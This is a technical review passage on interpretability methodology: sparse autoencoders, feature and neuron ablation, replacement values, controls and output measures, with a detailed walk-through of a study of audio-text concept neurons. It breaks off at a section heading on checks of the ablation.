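Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because of polysemantic neurons. In the version described by Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, the autoencoder converts an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$ of feature activations, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

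$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\top (x - b))\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^\top z + b.$$

$\mathrm{ReLU}$ sets negative entries to zero, and $\mathrm{TopK}$ keeps only the $K$ largest of the rest. Training adjusts the two weight matrices and $b$, without labels, to minimise the error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert$ over a large number of recorded activations. Because each reconstruction can use only $K$ features, training favours directions that recur across many inputs, and researchers hope that each will correspond to one concept. Other versions replace $\mathrm{TopK}$ with a penalty on the total size of the feature activations, which can make the reconstruction less accurate.

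The reconstruction is never perfect. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ its activation and $\epsilon$ the remaining error, then

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i v_i + \epsilon.$$

An experimenter can ablate feature $j$ by setting $f_j$ to zero and leaving everything else unchanged, including the error, which gives $x - f_j v_j$. This differs from projecting out the direction $v_j$, because it changes nothing when the feature is inactive, and other features and the error may still contribute along $v_j$ when it is active. If the network still recognizes the concept after the ablation, the information may have remained in another feature or in the error.

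Sparse autoencoders have other weaknesses. Dhimoïla and colleagues note that the learned features often vary substantially with the random seed used in training, so researchers should repeat an ablation with a second autoencoder. Brinkmann and colleagues note that the method recovers only linearly encoded concepts, and that simple differences between average activations have worked better for fine-grained steering. They trained their autoencoder mostly on English text and had to check that it also reconstructed activations from other languages. With a multimodal network, researchers need the same check for each modality, since a feature for barking may be missing simply because the autoencoder was trained on too little sound.

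### Features labelled by modality

Lanza and colleagues (June 2026) tried to classify features as visual, textual or multimodal. They examined the first 5,000 of the 131,072 features in a sparse autoencoder ($K = 256$) trained on layer 24 of the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT. Their data were images with questions and answers. For each feature, they found the five examples with the highest average activation over the image tokens and the five with the highest average over the text tokens. They then asked a larger vision-language model to describe what each group had in common.

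If a feature had both a visual and a textual description, the researchers compared the two with the text encoders of CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN. They called the feature multimodal if the cosine similarity exceeded 0.8 with both encoders. Otherwise, they assigned it to the modality whose description better fitted the examples behind it. This produced 2,291 textual features, 470 visual ones and 132 multimodal ones.

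Only 249 features had two descriptions to compare, and the number of these counted as multimodal fell from 223 at a similarity threshold of 0.7 to 23 at 0.9. Lanza and colleagues chose 0.8 as a compromise between coverage and consistency, but it is hard to say which threshold is right without knowing how similar the descriptions of unrelated features are. The labels also varied with the data. Among the first 1,000 features, 19 were labelled multimodal using the original dataset and 9 using a second one.

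Two other problems make it harder to choose which of these features to ablate. The larger model received the question and answer when it described the images, and the images when it described the text, which probably made the two descriptions more alike. Every example also contained an image and text about it, so a feature active at the word "kayak" might have been responding to information from the image. Text without an image would be a cleaner test. Lanza and colleagues forced three features to about 20 times the average activation and observed changes in the model's stories, but they say their findings don't establish a causal relationship.

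The small number of multimodal features is consistent with the split by modality that ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to find in dual encoders. Dhimoïla and colleagues, who reduced that split by rewarding shared features, also distinguish between which inputs activate a feature and whether the information it carries is specific to those inputs. A label such as "visual" can refer to either. An image feature for "dog" and a text feature for "dog" would each be active in only one modality but carry the same concept. Ablating either would look like removing a spoke, even if the underlying neurons served both modalities. A split between features is therefore weak evidence against a hub until a differently trained autoencoder finds the same split.

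### Grammatical features shared across languages

Brinkmann and colleagues directly compared removing shared features with removing specific ones, using languages in place of modalities. They studied Llama-3-8B, trained mainly on English, and Aya-23-8B, built to support 23 languages. For each language and grammatical concept, such as plural number or past tense, they trained a linear probe on the activations after layer 16. They then estimated every feature's effect on each probe with a more accurate variant of the gradient method above, and kept the 32 most influential features for each language and concept.

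For a given concept, up to 50% of these features were shared across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The autoencoder has more than 22,000 features, so two random sets of 32 would usually have none in common. Some overlap could still come from features that matter for any grammatical judgement. A rough guide to how much is the overlap between the shared features for two different grammatical values, which averaged 13.9% but was 40.6% for "singular" and "masculine".

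Brinkmann and colleagues called a feature multilingual if it was in the top 32 for at least two languages. Ablating all the multilingual features lowered the accuracy of Llama's probes to 61% on average, which the paper describes as near chance. Ablating only the quarter that were most widely shared and influential lowered it to 64%. Ablating features specific to one language had little effect. But this comparison probably favours the shared features, since a feature with a large effect is more likely to reach the top 32 in several languages. Matching the two groups for total estimated effect would be fairer.

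The ablations also measured only what probes could detect, so they don't show that the model lost the ability to use the plural. A separate experiment tested the model's output in translations between English, French, German and Turkish. The researchers set one multilingual feature to a multiple of its highest recorded activation and checked whether the translation changed, for example from present to past tense. Adjusting a single feature often changed the intended concept, and other grammatical concepts seldom changed with it. For some concepts, though, one feature was often not enough, and extreme settings sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a probe seemed to affect the model's output much less.

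The same design would work for photographs, sounds and text, with the recognition task replacing the probes. However, sharing is more likely between languages than between these kinds of input, because languages all reach the model as text.

### Selectivity and importance

Many studies begin with the units that respond most selectively to a concept. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such units are also the most important. They measured selectivity as

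$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average over all other classes. A unit with averages of 6 and 2 has a selectivity of 0.5. One that is active for a single class has a selectivity of 1.

In one study, researchers removed units one at a time from three image classifiers. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm done by removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

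Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that Morcos and colleagues had averaged over all classes. They removed a unit selective for beds from a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 15 points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.04 points. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger maximum loss in any one class, though selectivity still did not predict a larger overall loss.

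Both results can be right, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Someone looking for "dog" cares about the loss of accuracy on that class, so selectivity is a reasonable way to choose candidate units. Ablation is still necessary, because a selective unit may have redundant copies or little influence on the answer.

Leavitt and Morcos raised a different objection in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020). Removing units from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units, and redundancy can make the results misleading even for the trained network. They therefore penalised selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises the outcome: networks don't need to learn class selectivity, and learning it can impair them. This matters for theories of how networks must work. An ablation study of one trained network has a narrower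 aim, and that network may well depend on selective units that another could do without.

Gradient scores like Schwettmann and colleagues' come closer to measuring a unit's importance because they include its effect on the answer as well as its activation. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) proposes another contribution score, calculated for each noun in a caption, and uses plain activation only as a baseline.

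### Choosing and testing on separate data

Units can appear to respond to a concept purely by chance. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, none of which distinguishes dogs from other animals, and an experimenter records their activations for 20 photographs of dogs and 20 of other animals. The 500 neurons that respond most strongly to the dogs relative to the other animals will show an average difference of about 0.65 standard deviations, but their expected difference on new photographs is zero. If the experimenter picks 500 neurons for photographs and 500 for text in this way, about 25 will be in both sets by chance and look like shared neurons.

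Ablations have the same problem if experimenters use the same inputs to choose units and to measure the loss from removing them. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever unit most reduced accuracy for a given class. Ten removals lowered that accuracy by more than 40%, while removing random units made almost no difference. The comparison exaggerates the gap because they chose the ten units for causing the loss they reported. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since in their single-unit ablations the classes that lost accuracy matched what the unit responded to.

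Schwettmann and colleagues scored neurons for a particular word and photograph, then removed them while the model captioned the same photograph. This lowered the word's probability for that photograph, but the set of neurons can differ between photographs, so the result doesn't identify a fixed set that GPT-J needs for horses in general. Brinkmann and colleagues chose features by their effect on probes and then measured the accuracy of those same probes, so their translation experiment is the more independent test.

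The remedy is to fix the list of units before measuring the loss on new inputs. These inputs should differ from the first set in anything that could have skewed the selection, such as speakers, backgrounds and the wording of questions. Researchers can also repeat the whole selection with shuffled labels and ablate the units it yields, which is a stricter baseline than ablating a random set.

When a network takes several kinds of input, researchers can choose units using photographs alone, then remove them and test recognition from sound and text. If recognition from sound and text also falls, and falls more than it does when the shuffled-label units are removed, the selection can't have created the appearance of sharing. If it doesn't fall, shared units may still exist but rank too low on photographs to be selected.

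## Removing a component: replacement values, amounts and controls

Two researchers who ablate the same units in the same network can get different results if they replace the removed activations with different values, intervene at different token positions, compare with different controls or score the answers differently. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested such choices in a related method, activation patching. When they changed only how they corrupted the input, or only how they scored the output, they detected different attention heads in the same model on the same task.

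### The replacement value

Let $A(x)$ be a component's activation on input $x$, and let $M_A(x, a)$ be the network's output when an experimenter sets that activation to $a$ and runs the rest of the network. The four main types of ablation differ only in $a$. The formulas here follow *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), which introduced the last of the four types.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Question it answers |
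|---|---|---|
| Zero | $a = 0$ | How well does the network do if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | $a = \mathbb{E}_{x'}[A(x')]$ | How well does it do if the component adds its average amount to every input? |
| Resample | $a = A(x')$ for a random input $x'$ | How well does it do if the component responds to an unrelated input? |
| Optimal | $a = \arg\min_{a'} \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}(M_A(x,a'), M(x))$ | How well can it do with the best single constant? |

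In the last row, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated network's output is from the original output. None of the four replacement values depends on the current input, so each removes everything the activation could convey about that input, but they can do very different amounts of damage.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5.2 when the input contains a dog and 4.8 when it doesn't, and half of all inputs contain one. Its average is 5.0, and only the difference of 0.4 carries information about dogs. Mean ablation moves the activation by 0.2. Zero ablation moves it by 5.0 on average, which is 12.5 times the informative difference. Later layers were trained with the neuron's average contribution in the residual stream, so removing it may make recognition collapse even if those layers hardly use the 0.4 difference. Resample ablation leaves the activation unchanged half the time and otherwise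 moves it by 0.4, which gives later layers the wrong signal.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the same split for attention heads, with $A(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both the average $\mu$ and the variation $\delta(x)$, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The paper relies on zero ablation because the versions of mean ablation it tried often showed little difference between groups of heads. It interprets a large loss only as evidence that the model needs the heads "under complete removal". This is suitably cautious, but larger differences between groups are a poor reason to prefer zero ablation, since they may come from removing $\mu$.

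Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement value can increase the loss. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect experimenters want to measure, but it can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. In their example, a classifier has two possible inputs with different labels and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, its best option is to give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If an experimenter replaces the component's activation with the one from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite.

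Optimal ablation makes this second effect as small as possible for a replacement that ignores the input. Drawing the value at random averages the losses for different constants, so the result can't be lower than the loss for the best constant. Li and Janson search for that constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. The mean would be optimal if the output depended linearly on the activation and the loss were squared error, but neither is generally true of language models.

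They compared the methods on GPT-2 small using indirect object identification (IOI), a much-studied task in which the model should complete prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. For a typical component, optimal ablation therefore avoided about two-thirds of the loss from mean ablation while removing the same information.

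Li and Janson acknowledge that the constant fitted in optimal ablation may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. The constant can also favour common answers. If most inputs show dogs, the best constant may push the output towards "dog", so researchers should fit it on balanced inputs and test on different ones.

More recent comparisons suggest that the choice between zero and mean ablation matters a lot in some models and very little in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed the 1% of units it had linked to each of several grammatical phenomena. In five models, the losses from zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. Average activations in these models were close to zero, so the two methods inserted almost the same values. In GPT-2, where the averages often differ significantly from zero, the correlation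 was 0.541.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads that Llama-3.1-8B uses for school maths problems. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, while performance on general tasks fell by 1.0% with either method.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared replacement values in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate tasks and concepts in language models. They kept a small circuit and replaced the activations outside it with means, optimal constants or activations from a counterfactual input, which resembles the original but differs in something that matters to the task, such as a name. For IOI in GPT-2, they used the same gradient-based search with each type of replacement value and measured how far the resulting circuits' performance was from the full model's, averaged over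 many circuit sizes. The distance was 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants, compared with 0.75 for random circuits.

However, they also scored every circuit using counterfactual values, which favours circuits found using the same values. They could check the search results directly in a model they had trained to contain a known circuit, where the AUC was 0.73 with counterfactual values, 0.78 with means and 0.77 with optimal constants. The benchmark therefore doesn't show which value is best for ablating a suspected hub.

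Mean ablation seems a sensible default, with zero and optimal ablation as checks on the final set of units. If only zero ablation causes a loss, the shift is probably the reason. The average must include inputs both with and without the concept. For the neuron in the example, an average over photographs of dogs alone would be 5.2, so mean ablation would leave its response to dogs unchanged.

### The number of units

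If researchers remove too few units, they can miss a hub, because the units left in it may be enough for the task. If they remove too many, every task fails, as it would if the units were needed for all tasks. Researchers can identify a hub only between these extremes, where recognition fails but the comparison tasks still work. They can't know in advance how many units that takes, so they should rank the units once and remove more and more of them from the top of the list.

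*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ablates sets of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20, 32 and 50 heads, continuing up to every head in the model. Most sets are about 1.6 times as large as the one before, so the sweep covers small sets in detail without thousands of runs. The shape of the resulting curve helps distinguish an evenly distributed code from redundant copies.

The paper compares each ranking with five random orderings of the heads. Every point on a random curve includes all the heads removed at earlier points, so one crucial head near the start of an ordering can lower the rest of the curve. Five curves with about 20 points each are therefore only five random samples. Testing many sizes also makes it more likely that a striking gap will appear at some size by chance, so the written prediction should state over how many consecutive sizes the gap must persist.

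The separate effects of units may not add up, so testing units one at a time can't replace a sweep. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues measured the exact effect of replacing each connection and built circuits from the connections that mattered most. For IOI in Qwen-2.5, these circuits were at a distance of 0.49 from the full model, compared with 0.15 for circuits based on a gradient approximation of the same effects. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for the exact method because it is slow, which may explain part of the difference. They also note that both methods score each connection separately, which may poorly predict the effect of replacing many together.

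### The token positions

In a vision-language model, a neuron can be active at the image tokens, the words of the question and the last token, where the model produces its answer. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, treat the same neuron at different positions as separate components, and divide the positions into the data (an image or an equivalent text), the question and the last token. Removing a neuron at every position combines effects that could be tested separately for each of these three groups.

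Removing a neuron at all positions can make it look like part of a hub even if it serves only text. Suppose a neuron responds only to the written word "dog", and every test, including those with photographs and sounds, lists "dog" among the possible answers. Removing the neuron at all positions could then harm recognition from all three modalities. Removing it only at the image or sound tokens would do no harm, which would show that it isn't part of a hub.

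A unit may be part of a hub even if removing it at the image tokens has no effect. By the later layers, information about the dog may have moved to the question or the last token, and shared units may process it there. Researchers should therefore test the image tokens, the question tokens and the last token separately as well as together.

The replacement value also needs to suit the position. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 3.0 at image tokens and 0.2 at text tokens, and image tokens make up 90% of the sample. Replacing every activation with the overall average, 2.72, shifts the activation by 0.28 at the average image token and by 2.52 at the average text token. Text recognition may therefore suffer more only because the replacement is further from the neuron's usual value at text tokens.

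Li and Janson computed a separate average activation for each prompt position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one combined average for all later positions. With separate averages throughout, the "average" at the last position would be the longest prompt's own activation, because no other prompt reaches that position. Recordings of different lengths need a similar correction.

For zero ablation, they also left the first position unchanged. It holds the same padding token for every input, so it carries no information about the input, but attention heads may attend to it when no other token is relevant. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* sets heads to zero at every position, so part of the damage it measures could come from changing the first one.

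### The controls

Without a random set of the same size for comparison, researchers may conclude that their chosen units are special when removing any set that large would lower performance. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing five random heads lowered performance on the maths problems by about 6%, far less than the 40.6% for the chosen heads. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean ablation of the chosen units lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, but ablating random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the effect could have come from the number of units removed.

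Five random sets are too few to rule out luck. If the chosen set were no different from a random one, it would still do more harm than all five in one case out of six. With 19 random sets, this would happen in one case out of 20.

The random set should also contain the same types of component. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, drew their controls from outside the circuit and matched the numbers of attention heads and MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of these components but up to 41% of a circuit. An unmatched random set would consist almost entirely of heads, and researchers might then mistake the general importance of MLP blocks for the importance of the particular ones in the circuit. Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. They measured the effect of removing the circuit as

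$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the control set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact network}}.$$

If a network's accuracy is 90% when intact, 85% without the control set and 40% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is $(85 - 40)/90 = 0.5$.

Matching controls by layer keeps researchers from crediting the chosen units with an effect that removing any units in those layers would have. *Thought Anchors* (2025) studied heads that concentrate their attention on a few steps of a model's reasoning. These heads are more common in late layers, so the control ablation removed the same number of randomly chosen other heads from each layer.

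This worked for ablations of 128 and 256 heads, but at 512 the selected heads made up most of some late layers, leaving too few others for the control. If 60% of a layer's heads were selected, the control consisted of the lowest-scoring 60%, so a fifth of the layer's heads were in both sets. This overlap can hide a real difference between the sets. For zero ablation, it would also make sense to match the average size of the activations, because removing a neuron that averages 5.0 shifts the residual stream more than removing an otherwise similar one that averages 0.1.

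Removing units selective for one modality is a control for the claim that sharing matters. Removing shared units may impair recognition from sound only because those units respond strongly to sound. To check this, researchers can remove an equal number of the units most selective for sound, and do the same for images and text. Removing each of these sets should mainly impair recognition from its own modality, unlike removing a hub. Lin and colleagues applied most of the controls described here, including removal of the units most specific to audio.

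To separate the loss of a concept from general damage, researchers should use comparison tasks that match the target task in modality, question format and difficulty. They can also remove units chosen for another task and check whether performance on the target task drops as much as it does when they remove the units chosen for the target task.

Li and Subramani did this with six tasks. With one of their two selection methods, removing a task's own heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those chosen for the other tasks. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. Yet for most tasks, removing the chosen components did clearly more harm than removing the random controls. Comparison with a random set can therefore show that the chosen components are important, but not that they are specific to the task.

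Researchers also need to read the wrong answers, because a network that produces gibberish, leaves its answer unfinished or always chooses option (a) gets a low recognition score even if it still represents dogs. *Thought Anchors*, for example, counted a response as incorrect if it reached the cut-off point without an answer, so a lower score could reflect unfinished reasoning as well as wrong results. Reporting the share of unusable responses separately prevents researchers from mistaking broken output for a lost concept. Listing which wrong answers replace the right ones also helps. If the network now calls dogs wolves, it has probably lost a distinction between animals, whereas an equal spread of answers over all the options suggests guessing.

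### The measure

Accuracy is the most natural measure of recognition, but it changes only when an answer becomes right or wrong. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which is the network's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a particular wrong one:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{dog}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{cat}).$$

If "dog" and one alternative are the only possible answers, the probability of "dog" is $1/(1 + e^{-\mathrm{LD}})$, where LD is the logit of "dog" minus the logit of the alternative. Suppose that removing a component lowers this logit difference by 3 for every input. For a clear photograph, the logit difference falls from 6 to 3 and the probability from 99.8% to 95.3%, so the answer is still right. For a faint bark, the logit difference falls from 1 to −2 and the probability from 73% to 12%, so the answer is now wrong. Judged by either accuracy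 or probability, the component would look like a spoke for sound, although it contributes equally to the logit difference in both modalities.

The measure can also change which component seems more important. In the invented example below, the network chooses between three words.

| | Logit of "dog" | Logit of "cat" | Logit of "the" | Probability of "dog" | Logit difference, dog minus cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
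| Intact | 6 | 4 | 3 | 84% | 2 |
| Without component A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 67% | 2 |
| Without component B | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 69% | 1 |

Component A is slightly more important than component B when the measure is probability. Only B matters when the measure is the logit difference, and neither matters when it is accuracy, because "dog" always has the highest score. Component A supports animal names in general, while B helps to tell dogs from cats. Someone studying a hub for animals would want to detect A, so they should compare "dog" with a non-animal word such as "kettle". Mueller and colleagues concede that no measure is perfect and note that the choice of measure helps to define the task.

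Zhang and Nanda found such disagreements in GPT-2 small. Earlier research had identified the heads involved in IOI, including two that work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts by swapping one name for another, they detected both of these heads using logit difference but only one using probability. This is probably because a probability can't fall below zero, so if corrupting the prompt has already made the right answer improbable, a component that makes it even less probable is hard to detect. Such a component can also be hard to detect by ablation, because if the network is already 99% certain of the right answer, removing the component can't raise the probability much.

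Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the whole distribution of output probabilities before and after the ablation. Li and Janson used it because it needs far fewer examples than scoring against correct labels. However, it counts every change as a loss, even one that improves the answer, so it can't show by itself that recognition became worse.

MIB deals with this ambiguity by reporting two scores. With $m$ for the logit difference, $\mathcal{C}$ for the circuit, $\mathcal{N}$ for the full network and $\varnothing$ for the network with every component ablated, it defines faithfulness as

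$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A circuit that performs like the full network has a faithfulness of 1. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections, and compute two scores from the resulting curve. CPR is the area under the curve. CMD, the distance reported above for the GPT-2 circuits, is the area between the curve and 1.

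A circuit can have a faithfulness of 1.3 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer. At that size, it scores better than the full network on CPR but has an error of 0.3 on CMD. CMD is more useful for explaining everything the network does on a task. A suspected hub is hypothesized to support recognition, so a measure that distinguishes improvement from harm is better for testing it. Accuracy and the logit difference both do this, and reporting both for each modality shows whether unequal losses in accuracy come from unequal margins.

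## A complete ablation study: shared audio and text neurons

Lin and colleagues looked for neurons in audio-language models that represent the same attribute in sound and in text, such as anger in a voice and anger in a written sentence. They steered these neurons, removed them, and checked both results in several ways. They did not test whether recognizing an attribute from text depends on them, as it would if the neurons were a hub.

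### Three models and four tasks

Two of the models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, use Qwen2.5-7B as their decoder, which their developers trained further on audio and text. The third, DeSTA2.5-Audio, uses Llama-3.1-8B, which its developers left frozen. When DeSTA2.5-Audio detects speech in a clip, a separate model called Whisper transcribes the words, and the decoder reads the transcript as text alongside the audio.

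The recordings came from SAKURA, a benchmark with 500 clips for each of four tasks. A model has to identify a speaker's emotion (five possible answers), a speaker's gender (two), the language spoken (eight) or the animal making a sound (nine). It answers multiple-choice questions with the letter of an option. For the text inputs, Lin and colleagues wrote five sentences for each of the 24 answers, or labels, such as "The speaker feels angry" and "This is an angry voice". They used about 100 clips per task to choose neurons for the interventions and the other 400 or so to measure the effects.

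### The selection rule

Let $a_i^p(x)$ be the activation of neuron $i$ at token position $p$ for input $x$. The first step is to average it over the relevant positions $P(x)$, which are the audio tokens of a clip or the tokens of a written description. The second is to average over all inputs $X_c^m$ that have label $c$ in modality $m$:

$$\bar a_i(x) = \frac{1}{|P(x)|} \sum_{p \in P(x)} a_i^p(x), \qquad \mu_i^m(c) = \frac{1}{|X_c^m|} \sum_{x \in X_c^m} \bar a_i(x).$$

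Some neurons are highly active for every label, so Lin and colleagues subtract the average for the other labels in the task. With $C$ for the set of labels, a neuron's distinctiveness is

$$s_i^m(c) = \mu_i^m(c) - \frac{1}{|C|-1} \sum_{c' \neq c} \mu_i^m(c').$$

A neuron that averages 5.0 for all five emotions has a distinctiveness of 0. One that averages 0.9 for anger and 0.1 for each of the other four has a distinctiveness of 0.8 for anger. For each label, the researchers rank the neurons of all layers together, take the top $k$ for audio and the top $k$ for text, and keep those in both lists:

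$$S(c) = \mathrm{Top}_k^{\text{audio}}(c) \cap \mathrm{Top}_k^{\text{text}}(c).$$

They call the members of $S(c)$ cross-modal concept neurons.

### How far the two lists coincided

They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons in both lists by the number in either. They chose $k$ to give the largest overlap on the smaller set of clips, and $k$ was 100 or 200 in every case. They then selected the neurons again on the other clips. The average overlap between audio and text lists for the same label ranged from 0.09 to 0.26 across the twelve combinations of model and task. Two random lists would overlap by about 0.0001 to 0.0002.

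Random lists are too low a baseline, though, because the rule doesn't adjust for how much a neuron's activation varies, so neurons with highly variable activations can reach the top of many lists. A better baseline is the overlap between audio and text lists for different labels, which averaged 0.05 to 0.12. For emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, with $k = 100$, the audio and text lists for the same emotion shared about 30 neurons, compared with about 20 for different emotions. The overlap was larger for matching labels in all twelve combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in all nine that Lin and colleagues could test. They could not test gender, because with two labels there are only two ways to pair the lists.

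Cosine similarity between whole activation vectors hardly distinguished matching from mismatched labels. Lin and colleagues compared it with neuron overlap by calculating how much of the variation between label pairs came from whether the labels matched. For cosine similarity, that share was under 2% for emotion, gender and language, and at most 9.7% for animals. For the neuron overlaps, it ranged from 9% to 92%.

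That comparison favours the neurons, because the rule for selecting them subtracts the average for other labels, while the cosines were computed from raw activations. The results are good evidence against relying on the cosine similarity of raw activations, but they don't show that it is necessary to study individual neurons.

### Steering with values taken from text

If these neurons have the same function in both modalities, changing them by an amount calculated from text should change what a model recognises in a recording. To push a sad voice towards "happy", Lin and colleagues changed each neuron in $S(\text{happy})$ to

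$$\tilde a_i = a_i + \lambda \big( \mu_i^{\text{text}}(\text{happy}) - \mu_i^{\text{text}}(\text{sad}) \big),$$

with six values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 5. They did this for every label, starting from recordings with other labels as well as from silence and noise, and counted how often the model chose the target answer. For comparison, they steered five random sets of the same size.

The shared neurons beat the random sets by a significant margin for 42 of the 72 combinations of model and label: 18 of 24 in Qwen2.5-Omni, 17 of 24 in Audio Flamingo 3 and 7 of 24 in DeSTA2.5-Audio. Steering worked best for emotion (13 of 15) and worst for animals (12 of 27). In the most striking case, steering the shared neurons made Qwen2.5-Omni answer "happy" for every silent clip, compared with 20% of clips without steering and 45% with the best random set.

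A silent clip has no emotion to recognise, so the change in the answer must have come from the added values. The model had to reply with a letter, so making the word "happy" more likely as the next token would not have been enough to change its answer. But the researchers chose how many neurons to steer for each label from ablation results on the test clips. They acknowledge this and point out that they selected on a different outcome, which makes a large bias unlikely.

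Shared neurons are also concentrated in later layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, between 48% and 73% of each emotion's shared neurons were in the last quarter of the network, where any change might have a stronger effect on the answer. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the emotion test in that model with random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer. The shared neurons still outperformed all five random sets for every emotion, by nearly the same margin as before. Lin and colleagues did not repeat the ablations with layer-matched sets.

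### Decline onset

For the ablations, they combined the shared neurons of all the labels in a task and set them to zero at every token position. They measured accuracy on that task and, for comparison, on the other three. They repeated this with 14 values of $k$, from 25 to 256,000, which removed between 2 and about 500,000 neurons.

They summarised each curve by its decline onset, the smallest number of removed neurons at which accuracy falls by more than 10% of its starting value and stays that low for all larger sets. If a model starts at 60%, its onset is the size at which accuracy drops below 54% and does not recover. The ablation is selective if the task the neurons came from has an earlier onset than the comparison tasks.

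For Qwen2.5-Omni, the onset on the emotion task was at 1,618 neurons, or 0.3% of the 530,432 in the model's feed-forward blocks. The onset on the comparison tasks was at 71,812 neurons, or 13.5%. The table gives all twelve results, and its last column shows how often the target task still declined first when the researchers resampled the test questions 2,000 times.

| Task | Model | Onset on the target task | Onset on the other tasks | Target declined first |
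|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Qwen2.5-Omni | 1,618 | 71,812 | 100% |
| Emotion | Audio Flamingo 3 | 5,862 | 180,203 | 100% |
| Emotion | DeSTA2.5-Audio | 10,336 | 26,763 | 90% |
| Animal | Qwen2.5-Omni | 1,745 | 36,014 | 100% |
| Animal | Audio Flamingo 3 | 984 | 123,275 | 100% |
| Animal | DeSTA2.5-Audio | 5,973 | 5,973 | 25% |
| Gender | Qwen2.5-Omni | 1,255 | 264,115 | 100% |
| Gender | Audio Flamingo 3 | 74,073 | 251,664 | 39% |
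| Gender | DeSTA2.5-Audio | 317 | 93,948 | 100% |
| Language | Qwen2.5-Omni | 3,817 | 107,461 | 100% |
| Language | Audio Flamingo 3 | 19,538 | 102,782 | 100% |
| Language | DeSTA2.5-Audio | 5,430 | 5,430 | 3% |

Ten of the twelve ablations were selective, and nine of those remained selective in at least 90% of the resamples. The exception was gender in Audio Flamingo 3, where accuracy had fallen by 6.2 percentage points at the onset. For that fall to exceed 10% of the model's starting accuracy, the model must have started below 62%. With two possible answers, that isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing, which probably explains why the result is unstable.

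An onset shows when a loss begins but gives little information about its size. Lin and colleagues report losses on Qwen2.5-Omni's emotion task at three sizes around the onset. At $k$ = 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, emotion accuracy fell by 8.7%, 13.0% and 18.6% of its starting value, while the comparison tasks lost between 3.7% and 7.4%. Removing random sets lowered emotion accuracy by 2.2% to 3.9%. At these sizes, the loss on emotion is therefore only a few times larger than the loss on the other tasks. The onsets are a factor of 44 apart mainly because the comparison tasks didn't reach the 10% loss threshold until $k$ was much larger. The effect is selective, but near the onset it is much milder than the collapse one would expect from removing most of a hub.

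Resampling the questions also gives a 95% interval of 133 to 5,996 neurons for the emotion onset in Qwen2.5-Omni, so the figure of 1,618 is only a rough estimate, although the order of the two onsets is secure. The intervals account for chance variation in the test questions but not in the selection of neurons, which relied on as few as eight clips for some labels.

### Checks on the ablation

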